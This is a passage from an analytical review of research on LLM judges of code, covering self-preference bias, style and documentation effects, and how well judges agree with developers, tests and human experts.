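*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaced the panel with tasks that have checkable answers: mathematics, multiple-choice questions and MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extensive tests. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, seeing each pair in both orders. For code, the judges had to choose the more accurate function, a narrower criterion than helpfulness.

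Self-preference counts as *legitimate* when the judge picks its own answer and that answer is the only correct one. It is *harmful* when the judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one. The last two columns of the table below cover only pairs in which exactly one program passed the tests.

| Judge, on Python problems | Chose its own code, all pairs | Own code was right when chosen | Chose its own code when only the opponent's was right |
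|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31% | 85% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 81% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 11% | 87% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 77% | 48% |

When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own code, it was usually right to do so. But when its own code was wrong and the other program was correct, it still chose its own more than half the time. Both can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong where a weak opponent is right. Suppose a judge's own program is the correct one in 85 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks its own program in 80 of those and in 9 of the other 15. Then about 90% of its self-choices are correct, but it chooses wrongly in 60% of the pairs where the opponent's program is the correct one.

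The averages overstate the judges' accuracy when the other author is strong. Qwen2.5-72B found the correct program 91% of the time when the other author was Mistral 7B, a small open model, but only 42% of the time when it was GPT-4o. A claim that outputs beat good references depends on comparisons like the one with GPT-4o.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference on code. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 50% to 30% with step-by-step reasoning, and it was 5% for a version trained for long reasoning. The 5% isn't directly comparable, because the retrained model wrote its own new programs and so made different mistakes. Some of the other percentages may rest on few pairs. Qwen2.5-72B's rates against individual opponents include 90.0% and 87.5%, which could come from as few as ten and eight pairs.

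### How much survives a stricter baseline

A judge that got a problem wrong may be unable to recognise a right answer to it, whoever wrote the wrong one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore added a control. They took the problems on which the judge's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, swapped the judge's answer for another model's wrong answer, and asked again. Their measure is the difference in the probability of a wrong vote:

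$$\Delta s(x) = s(x, \text{own wrong answer}) - s(x, \text{another model's wrong answer})$$

where $s$ is the probability that the judge votes for the wrong answer over the same correct one. If the judge is merely confused by the problem, the two probabilities should be about equal.

They reran four earlier studies of self-preference with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. These are some of the results for Python problems:

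| Judge | Probability of voting for its own wrong code | Excess over another model's wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.0% | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.8% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | −0.4 |

Across all eleven judges of code, the average fell from about 33% to 4 points. The excess was statistically significant for seven of them, so self-preference didn't disappear, but most of what earlier studies had measured was ordinary error. (The first column isn't comparable with the rates in the previous table, since it averages probabilities instead of counting choices.)

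If the candidate is wrong and the reference right on a fifth of tasks, an excess of 10 points adds only about 2 points to the win rate. INDICT's lead is far larger, and it also came from a judge outside the candidates' model families.

The control may also remove too much. If some of the substitute answers came from a model in the judge's family, subtracting them removes part of any preference for that family. The substitutes' errors may also have been more or less obvious than the judge's own, although Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

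Reasoning helped less reliably under this baseline, reducing the excess in some cases and increasing it in others, particularly for Qwen models. One plausible reading is that reasoning makes judges more accurate in general, which lowers harmful self-preference without making them less partial.

Neither study provides much evidence about pairs in which both programs work. Both studies exclude these pairs because no test can determine which program should win. Such pairs may make up most of a helpfulness comparison between a competent system and a sound reference.

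### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own answers to equally good ones. Twenty models answered 100 everyday instructions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones, and a choice counted only if the model made it with the answers shown in both orders.

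| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. A judge from the candidate's family therefore does not necessarily inflate the win rate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have lowered it.

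The baseline is the rate at which the judge picks a designated answer when neither answer is its own. I don't think subtracting it removes the judge's general tastes in style and length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Their definition counts every pair of answers twice, with each answer as the designated one in turn, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. Subtracting it corrects for indecision but not for taste, so a judge that likes terse answers and also writes them would still appear to favour its own.

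The answers are also only loosely matched on quality. The two scorers differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the margin for calling answers equal. Human experts agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. Only three of the 100 tasks involved writing code, so the ranking of judges shouldn't be assumed to hold for programs.

### Familiar text

Judges usually aren't told who wrote what, so a preference for their own output has to depend on something in the text. One candidate is familiarity, which researchers measure by *perplexity*. For a text of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), a model's perplexity is

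$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If it gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a model's own writing tends to be predictable to it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compares LLM judges' choices with human votes on pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, grouped by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Judges generally favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six models in the main test did so more strongly than people.

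They then separated pairs that included the judge's own answer from pairs that didn't. For the same four models, the win rate at a given difference in perplexity was about the same in both groups. So the judges seem to have favoured familiar text whether or not they had written it. But the evidence is correlational, and predictable text may also be clearer or more conventional in ways nobody measured. Most of the models were from 2023, but the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the team added later also responded to perplexity more than people did.

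GPT-4 had the largest self-preference bias in the study by Wataoka and colleagues. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. The study defines the bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.52. GPT-4's perplexity couldn't be calculated because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities.

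Those two rates are the accuracies $s$ and $t$ from the correction formula, and they show how misleading a bias score can be without a win rate. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, or 87.6%. GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 89.9%, only 2.3 points more, because it had few losses to misjudge. A judge with the same accuracies would give a 76% win rate to a system that people preferred half the time. Some of the gap between $s$ and $t$ may also come from noise in the human votes, since the few comparisons that a dominant model loses probably include many close calls.

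For code, familiarity could lead a judge to favour either the generated program or the reference solution. Generated programs may be more predictable to the judge than a programmer's idiosyncratic solution. But published benchmark solutions may be in the judge's training data, and a memorised reference would be very predictable.

### Recognition and agreement

Another proposed explanation is that judges recognise their own work. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) used multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each model chose an option and explained its choice, and judges then compared their own answers with those of other models. When the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges that identified an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it (correlation 0.63).

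Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and to favour them when they were wrong. In four additional judges, accuracy on these cases rose by about 3 to 7 percentage points, with Mistral Small going from 26.8% to 33.5%. The same edits had much less effect when the judge was comparing two other models' answers, and human annotators found no difference in quality across 500 examples, so clumsier wording doesn't explain the result.

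Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Unlike the two-word change, this increased both self-recognition and harmful self-preference. They attribute this to the judge choosing the answer it agreed with once it could no longer compare styles. In a further test, they attached the judge's own style of reasoning to the competitor's correct option. The three stronger models then chose the correct option more often, so style still affected their choices alongside belief.

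Rewriting had a different effect in the earlier DBG study, probably because an outside model rewrote both answers. When DeepSeek-V3 put both answers into the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2. Rewriting by an outside model makes both answers less familiar to the judge, whereas a judge that paraphrases only its competitor's answer leaves its own unchanged.

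Rewriting an output cannot remove agreement between the judge and the candidate, and it would be strange to want that, since a judge has to use its beliefs about what is correct. Agreement is a problem when both misread a task in the same way. For example, two models from one family might both return zero for an empty list because both treat it as good practice, and renaming variables won't change that.

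Mahbub and Feng also took wrong Python programs by two Llama models, had a Qwen model rewrite them in a different coding style, and kept the versions whose output was unchanged on the given tests. The Llama judges then compared these versions with correct programs by other models.

| Correct program by | Llama 3.1 70B accuracy, before → after | Llama 3.3 70B accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
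| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% → 35% | 23% → 55% |
| GPT-4o | 37% → 37% | 39% → 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33% → 43% | 67% → 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 22% → 22% | 38% → 50% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14% → 22% | 13% → 13% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18% → 18% | 14% → 36% |

Accuracy never fell, but recognition doesn't explain all of the gains. Against Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.3 never recognised its own programs, before or after the rewrite, yet its accuracy went up. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, its accuracy more than doubled while its recognition stayed at about 14%. Two other explanations fit these cases better: the rewrite made the programs less familiar to the judge, or it made them look worse to any reader. A third-party judge could have tested the second explanation. There are so few programs that a single verdict can move some of these figures by more than 10 points.

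### Style in code from recent models

*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, September 2026) provides the most direct evidence on code. Its five main models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When shown one program and asked whether they had written it, the models did little better than chance. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on a model's own code and on other code, was between 49% and 58%. GPT-5 never claimed authorship in 1,668 trials.

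Some models appeared to recognise their own program very well when shown two. Claude Haiku picked its own code 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 but only 32% of the time against GPT-5. Length and documentation explain the difference, because most models claimed the longer, better documented program, and Claude's programs are usually longer than DeepSeek's and shorter than GPT-5's. Across 14 combinations, accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with how often the model's own program was longer.

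Models could also tell two coding styles apart but misidentify which model wrote which. GPT-5.3-Codex correctly identified Claude Opus 4.6's code in only 8% of pairs where the other sample came from a smaller Gemini model. It expected Claude's code to have documentation, which is true of Claude Haiku but almost never of Opus on these tasks.

To compare quality, Barkhordar and Thapa had the two models that wrote the programs and a neutral model judge the same pairs, with the writers' names hidden. They instructed the judges to put correctness first and disregard comments and formatting. They then repeated the judging after a script had removed comments, descriptions and type annotations, given local variables neutral names and standardised the layout. These edits did not change the programs' test results.

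| How often the judge chose Claude Haiku's code over DeepSeek-V3's | Original code | Stripped code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (neutral) | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Claude favoured its own code by nearly 12 points compared with Gemini, the only clear self-preference in the four pairings. This preference disappeared on the stripped code. Claude also favoured documented programs when it had written neither, so most of its apparent self-preference was a preference for documentation. When GPT-5 was paired with DeepSeek-V3, all three judges chose GPT-5's code about 71% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 preferred the other model's code in every pairing.

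The middle row is more relevant to a claim about references. Gemini had written neither program, yet it gave Claude's code a 63% win rate, not far below INDICT's 65.8%. Its preference disappeared when a script removed the comments and annotations, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore comments. Correctness can't explain the drop, because the script didn't affect it. The comparison is imperfect because removing the comments and annotations made 72 pairs identical, and these had to be excluded. The programs were also short, averaging between 7 and 20 lines, and longer code may give judges more substance to evaluate.

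The stripped code still contained traces of the model that wrote it. A small classifier trained on the programs could identify GPT-5's stripped code in 93% to 96% of pairs with other models' code. The judges did no better than 58% on those pairs, so they weren't using these traces, at least without training.

### Human text against machine text

All of these experiments compare one model's output with another's, so they can't measure a preference for machine text over human text. Measuring that preference requires human-written text and, ideally, human readers whose choices show how much of it is justified.

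*AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) had language models and human raters choose between consumer products, academic papers and films. In each choice, a person had written one description and a language model the other. The models tended to choose the items described by a language model, and did so more often than the raters. Better writing would have been enough to explain this preference if the raters had fully shared it. However, the human baseline was small, and choosing a product from its description differs from choosing a program. People and models may also prefer different qualities in a description, so the gap shows a difference in taste, which is not necessarily an error.

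*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) measures how many words and phrases a model's summary shares with a human one, and finds that judges favour the model's summary more often as the overlap shrinks. We would expect this if judges' tastes have less effect when the texts are similar. But two summaries with little in common may also differ more in quality, and the judges were small models with at most 12 billion parameters. For code, the finding suggests checking whether a candidate's lead is concentrated on tasks where its code is least similar to the reference.

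*Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025), a study of search evaluation, found no clear bias tied to machine-written text in a preliminary test. Style may have less influence when judging whether a document is relevant to a query than when judging which of two answers is better. The preference for machine-written text therefore seems real in some settings, but its size in one setting doesn't reliably predict its size in another, and none of the three studies measured it on code.

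### What a judge from another family can fix

Using a judge from a different family removes $\phi$ from the win rate but not $\mu$. It also doesn't remove any preference for documentation, as Gemini's verdicts on Claude's code show.

INDICT's judge, GPT-3.5, came from a different model family than the Llama and CommandR models that wrote the code, so self-preference could affect its verdicts mainly because it also advised the critics. Machine-text preference is harder to assess because nobody knows who wrote the references. The preference would add its full effect to INDICT's lead if programmers wrote them, but would largely cancel out if a language model did. If that model was one of OpenAI's, GPT-3.5 may have favoured the references, which would make the published win rate too low.

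Benchmark authors could settle much of this by recording who wrote each reference and the name and version of any model involved. For existing benchmarks, a researcher can extend the test with decorated references by using Mahbub and Feng's restyling. A model from neither family rewrites each reference in its own style, the researcher keeps only the rewrites that still pass the tests, and the judge compares them with the originals. If the judge clearly prefers the rewrites, that would suggest either that it favors the rewriter's style or that the rewrites are easier to read.

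## How far judges agree with programmers and with tests

The biases described so far would matter less if judges still chose the code programmers choose. Researchers have found that the best judges match test results fairly well but match people's choices much less often.

### Choices developers made at work

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* presents TRACE, a method for comparing judges with developers who were choosing code for their own use. The Carnegie Mellon University team took about 500 pairs of outputs written by language models from each of three settings. For completions, a code editor add-on offered two continuations of the developer's file, and the developer inserted one. For edits, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and picked one of two edited versions. For chat, visitors to Chatbot Arena asked for code and voted between two answers.

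The team asked 13 judges to predict these choices, showing them each pair in both orders and allowing no ties. The judges included general models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as models trained to judge and two reward models. The reward models score each output separately, so they can't have a position bias.

| | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on order-consistent verdicts | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) |
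| Pairs on which that judge was consistent | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| That judge's accuracy, counting inconsistent verdicts as wrong | 55.6% | 32.0% | 24.4% |
| Best accuracy averaged over both orders | 64.8% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 53.5% (Skywork Critic) | 63.7% (GPT-5 mini) |
| Engineers' majority choice matched the developer's | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The paper's main result, that the best judges scored 6 to 18 points above chance, comes from the top row. That row counts only pairs on which the judge chose the same output in both orders, which makes inconsistent judges look better than they are. Atla Selene 1 scored highest on chat, but it was consistent on only 181 of the 500 pairs. GPT-5 mini was consistent on 439 and right on 65.6% of those, so it was the more useful judge.

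The paper also reports a stricter accuracy that, based on the published percentages, appears to count every inconsistent verdict as wrong. This puts many judges far below 50%, even though a judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other does no worse than guessing. Averaging the two orders gives such verdicts half credit. The paper doesn't print this average, but it can be calculated from the two accuracies it does print. On edits, even the best judge's 53.5% can't be distinguished from guessing with 500 pairs.

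Three engineers reviewed 30 pairs from each setting, and the bottom row shows how often their majority choice matched the original developer's. TRACE reports that the engineers beat the best judge by 22.5 points on completions, 15.9 on edits (which should be 19.7 according to the paper's own table) and 12.4 on chat. Those leads use the judges' strict accuracy. If the judges' accuracy is averaged over both orders, the leads are 18.5, 13.2 and 6.3 points. With 30 pairs per setting, only the lead on completions is too large to be chance.

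The team kept only cases where the developer had chosen the second of the two completions, because people who choose the first may not have read the other. Preferences in this set are probably clearer than usual, so both the engineers and the judges should find them easier to identify. The paper gives no information about the original developers' experience.

### What developers and judges weigh differently

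To explain the disagreements, the TRACE team built a list of about ten criteria for each setting. GPT-4o proposed some after reading sample pairs, the three engineers' written reasons supplied others, and a language model merged the two lists. GPT-5.1 then marked which output in each pair did better on each criterion. The team fitted a logistic regression to the developers' choices and another to each judge's verdicts. In outline,

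$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{A chosen}]}{\Pr[\text{B chosen}]} = \sum_i \beta_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if output A is better on criterion $i$, −1 if B is better and 0 if they are equal. The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the weight of that criterion, and the quantity of interest is the judge's weight minus the developers'.

In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to detailed explanations of the code. The gap was 0.36 for GPT-5, so if two answers are otherwise equal, its odds of picking the better explained one are about 1.4 times a developer's. The paper summarises this as judges preferring longer explanations and developers shorter ones, although the criterion measures clarity and detail, not length. Judges also gave less weight than developers to solutions adapted to the user's particular field. The gap was −0.74 for o3-mini, so its odds of picking the better adapted solution are roughly half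 a developer's.

For code completions, judges put more weight on whether the code followed the expected logic and less on whether it was explicit and easy to follow. In one example, two completions calculated how many days in a row a stock price had stayed at or below its current level. The developer chose the version that wrote out the first day's result separately. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts preferred the version that left it implicit.

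The pattern is less clear for edits. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B gave clarity less weight than developers did, and Skywork Critic gave it more. The usual worry is that judges favor comments more than developers do, but in the paper's opening example the developer preferred the edit with more comments and fewer error checks, and the judge preferred the one with fewer comments and more error checks.

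The team found 35 significant gaps between individual judges and the developers, but 13 judges and about 30 criteria give some 390 comparisons, of which around 20 would pass a 5% test by chance. The pooled results are stronger evidence, and they show that the judges as a group differed from developers on eight criteria. But each pooled result relies on a single estimate, from about 500 choices, of how much weight developers give the criterion. An error in that estimate would make all 13 judges look wrong in the same direction.

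Asking a judge what it values is a poor substitute for this kind of analysis. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, had 13 models choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted those descriptions. In the basic version of the test, GPT-5 mini's two choices matched 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 27% and Gemini 3 Flash's 35%. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so these models tended to choose the kind of code whose description they had just rejected. Several open models matched far more often, but mainly because they kept choosing the option in the same position. Qwen3-8B matched 90% of the time but never chose the same option again when the researchers swapped the order.

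### Agreement varies with the task

In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with people on three tasks: translating programs between languages, writing functions from a description, and summarising code in prose. For each task, models specialised in code gave three answers to each of 50 instructions. Two experts in the programming languages scored every answer from 1 to 5. The team averaged the two scores for each answer and counted a pair of answers as a tie if their averages were less than half a point apart, which made about a third of pairs ties. A judge guessing among "first", "second" and "draw" would be right 33% of the time.

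| Pairwise accuracy | Translation | Generation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one plain prompt | 57.3% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, combining 20 sampled verdicts (G-Eval) | 64.7% | 54.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o, several rounds in batches (BatchEval) | 65.3% | 52.7% | 36.3% |
| Prometheus 2, trained as a judge | 33.7% | 37.7% | 42.0% |

The ties make these figures hard to compare with accuracies from studies that don't allow ties. A judge that never answered "draw" couldn't score above about 67%. This may explain part of G-Eval's advantage, because the researchers set its threshold so that it declared about as many ties as the people did.

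Wang and colleagues also report that the large models' verdicts were very unstable when the order of the two outputs was reversed. They say GPT-4o with BatchEval gave the same judgment in both orders on 21.3% of translation pairs, but this is inconsistent with its reported accuracy. It judged 150 pairs in both orders, and 196 of its 300 verdicts were correct. At least 46 pairs (31%) must therefore have received two correct verdicts, which means the same judgment in both orders.

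The researchers probably counted how often the judge repeated a word, such as "first", after the outputs had changed places. A judge that always answers "first" would then score 100%. This would explain why Llama 2, with an accuracy of 36.0% on translation, has the highest "agreement" at 78.7%. If so, GPT-4o's low figures are a sign of stability, and the study doesn't support its conclusion that the best judges were inconsistent.

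Its result on summaries is easier to interpret. GPT-4o gave 5 out of 5 to a summary that described a method step by step. The two people gave it an average of 2.75 because they wanted a short statement of what the method did.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, got better results by asking about each quality separately. Nine raters scored 1,163 summaries of Java and Python functions, with three raters per summary. All nine had a master's degree in computing, four had a doctorate in software engineering, and they averaged 5.8 years of experience with Java and 6.9 with Python. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

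GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python when judging whether a summary covered the content of the code. It reached only 0.40 and 0.36 when judging whether the summary avoided unnecessary information. So in both studies judges were worse at penalising excess, and judging the helpfulness of a heavily commented program depends partly on the same skill.

### Picking the program that passes the tests

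When only one of two programs works, researchers don't need programmers to judge which is better. Jiang and colleagues built *CodeJudgeBench* from such pairs. Language models attempted recent programming contest problems, and the researchers paired an output that passed every test with one that failed. The benchmark has 2,103 pairs for writing code, 2,409 for repairing it and 840 for predicting the correct output of a test. The researchers averaged judges' accuracy over both orders of showing the two outputs, and guessing scores 50%.

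| Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% |
| Skywork Critic | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% |

Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better than those that weren't. Qwen3-8B beat Skywork Critic, which is nearly nine times its size and was trained for judging. The 26 judges date from mid-2025 or earlier, and models have become far better at programming since, so the best current judges probably score higher.

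Even the strong judges' accuracy shifted by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct program came first. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Given only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the working program in 90% of pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in 73% of pairs it had written itself, perhaps because the mistakes in its programs are subtler.

Comparing outputs directly is more accurate on this benchmark because separate scores often tie. When judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B, for example, scored the working program higher in 46.1% of pairs, scored the failing one higher in 7.3%, and tied on the rest. If each tie counts as half correct, its accuracy was 69%, against 77% for direct comparison. But when its two scores differed, QwQ was right 86% of the time, so separate scores may be better for a researcher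 who prefers fewer but more reliable verdicts.

Jiang and colleagues advise against removing comments, but removing them lowered average accuracy across 12 judges only from 70.3% to 69.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly. That loss seems worth accepting because comments can shift verdicts for reasons unrelated to whether the program works.

Judging a single program on a realistic task is harder. Crupi and colleagues used functions from open-source projects, some of which depend on code that wasn't included in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of their eight judges, accepted 72% of the working Java functions but also 50% of the failing ones. In Python it accepted 46% of the working functions and 35% of the failing ones. Its Cohen's kappa with the tests, another measure on which 0 is chance, was 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. The results were similar on functions that needed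 no outside code, so missing context wasn't the main cause of the errors.

Tests are sometimes wrong too. Before starting, the researchers checked all 460 problems in their benchmark. In 59 of them the reference solution failed the tests, and in 27 others an empty or dummy function passed. They removed these 86 problems, nearly a fifth of the total. Some reported wins over the original benchmark's references would therefore be wins over code that fails the tests.

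### When both programs work

An accuracy of 82% on *CodeJudgeBench* doesn't mean that a judge will agree with programmers on 82% of a benchmark's tasks. Suppose exactly one of the two outputs works on a share $q$ of tasks, and both work on the rest. If the judge's accuracy is $a$ on the mixed pairs and its agreement with programmers is $b$ where both work, then

$$\text{overall agreement} = qa + (1-q)b$$

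provided that programmers always prefer working code. With $q = 0.2$, $a = 0.82$ and $b = 0.6$, overall agreement is 64%. The smaller $q$ is, the more $b$ matters, and *CodeJudgeBench* can't measure $b$, because exactly one program works in each of its pairs.

Two judges appear in both *CodeJudgeBench* and TRACE, which makes it possible to check whether skill at one task carries over to the other. All figures below average the two orders.

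| | Picks the working program | Matches developers: completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 64.8% | 52.9% | 61.8% |
| Skywork Critic | 59.5% | 60.2% | 53.5% | 59.9% |

Claude leads by 20 points at finding working code, but by 5 points or less at predicting what developers choose. TRACE's pairs probably include some broken programs, so the lead might be even smaller if all the code worked. On TRACE, GPT-5 was only 2 to 3 points ahead of Llama 3.1 70B, which was released a year earlier and is much worse at programming. Newer models that program better will therefore not necessarily predict developers' preferences better.

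One reason is that programmers don't agree among themselves. Mokhova and colleagues collected 2,944 pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in commenting, modularity (division into separate functions), computational complexity or readability. They recruited 73 people with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering. Each had to identify the differences correctly in all eight pairs of a qualifying test. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B).

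Two people's ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points on average, compared with 1.94 if both had chosen numbers at random. On commenting, the average difference was 1.93, so the ratings show almost no agreement about how much commenting is right, although a group that mostly chose the extremes could differ this much and still agree somewhat. This matters when the candidate is heavily commented and the reference is terse.

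The models' ratings were closer to the average of three people's ratings than individual people's ratings were to each other, but comparing these distances is misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings were 1.49 points from the human average and Qwen3-Coder-30B's were 1.25. A person's ratings would also be closer to an average than to another person's, and a model can reduce its distance just by giving middling ratings.

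The spread of GPT-5 mini's ratings across the scale was closest to the human spread, but this resemblance was misleading because its ratings of individual pairs were 1.85 points from the human mean, one of the worst results. Claude had the highest rank correlation with people, at 0.45, so even the best model's ratings reflected only part of the engineers' shared judgment.

### The defence that experts disagree too

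Human experts disagree with each other, and researchers often cite this to defend LLM judges. No judge could match every developer when developers differ, so it is useful to compare how often a judge agrees with people with how often people agree with each other.

| | Measure | People with people | Best judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Same choice | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Edits | Same choice | 66.7% | 53.5% |
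| Chat | Same choice | 70.0% | 63.7% |
| Scores for translated code | Correlation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Scores for generated code | Correlation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Scores for summaries | Correlation | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Summary content, Java | Alpha | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Summary content, Python | Alpha | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Summary conciseness, Java | Alpha | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | Alpha | 0.57 | 0.36 |

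The three correlations in the people column come from an adjustment to Wang and colleagues' figures. Their two evaluators had a correlation of 0.86 with each other on translation, and BatchEval had 0.81 with the evaluators' average, which the paper calls near-human. But an average of two people is less noisy than either person alone. If two equally reliable raters correlate at $r$, a third rater like them would correlate with their average at

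$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}}$$

which is 0.89 for translation. The same adjustment raises 0.80 to 0.84 for generation and 0.74 to 0.79 for summaries. Crupi and colleagues compared the judge with the median of three raters, which also favours the judge a little.

The best judge scores below people in every row, though the gap is within the likely error on chat and on the content of Python summaries. So the defence holds for some tasks and fails badly for others. A researcher who relies on it needs figures from the same kind of task, where people and the judge answered the same question. Even then, the judge's errors may all favour one side.

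Expert disagreement may also mean that the researchers asked a vague question. Crupi and colleagues had hoped to reuse older summaries scored by 226 developers, but the developers agreed little about content, with an alpha of only about 0.2. Their own nine raters, who had written guidelines for every score, reached 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python. The raters and summaries also differed, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement. Still, if experts hardly agree about which code is more helpful, the researchers should first check whether they defined "helpful" clearly.

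### When agreement and quality part

All of these comparisons treat people's answers as the standard. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, tested that assumption outside programming. Five models and three trained people labelled 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. They could give each message several labels from a list of 72, which included teaching practices and student needs. The researchers measured agreement between two sources as the number of labels they shared divided by the number of different labels used by either, so two people who chose {A, B} and {B, C} would score one third.

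People agreed more with each other (0.52) than with the models (0.30), which would usually be taken to mean that the models were worse. The researchers then showed 855 pairs of label sets to another expert, who had a doctorate in education, had taught in schools, and didn't know who had produced each set. When one set came from a person and the other from a model, the expert preferred the human labels 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, a difference well within chance. Two of the models ranked above two of the three people overall. For some labels, the people agreed with one another but the expert sided with the models, which suggests that the people shared a mistaken reading.

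How often a judge agrees with people therefore doesn't prove whether it is good or bad. But this finding rests on one expert, and another might have decided differently. It also applies only partly to code. If "helpful" means what developers choose to use, an outside expert can't overrule their choices.

Developers may choose code before running it, so they can be wrong about which code is more helpful if "helpful" includes working correctly. TRACE's judges gave more weight than developers did to whether a completion worked as intended. In some disagreements on completions, the judge may have been right and the developer may have chosen a clearer program with a bug. The team could check this by running both completions, or by showing the two choices to another engineer, as Liu and colleagues did.

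### Model code against reference code

None of these studies had programmers choose between a model's solution and a benchmark's reference without being told how the two differed. In TRACE, *CodeJudgeBench* and Wang and colleagues' study, models wrote both outputs in every pair, so a preference for machine-written text wouldn't show.

Mokhova and colleagues came somewhat closer. For commenting and modularity, they took programs from existing datasets and had a small Google model write versions with more comments or more functions. But they told the engineers which program had more comments or functions, so the ratings measure opinions about commenting and modularity rather than an unprompted choice between two solutions.

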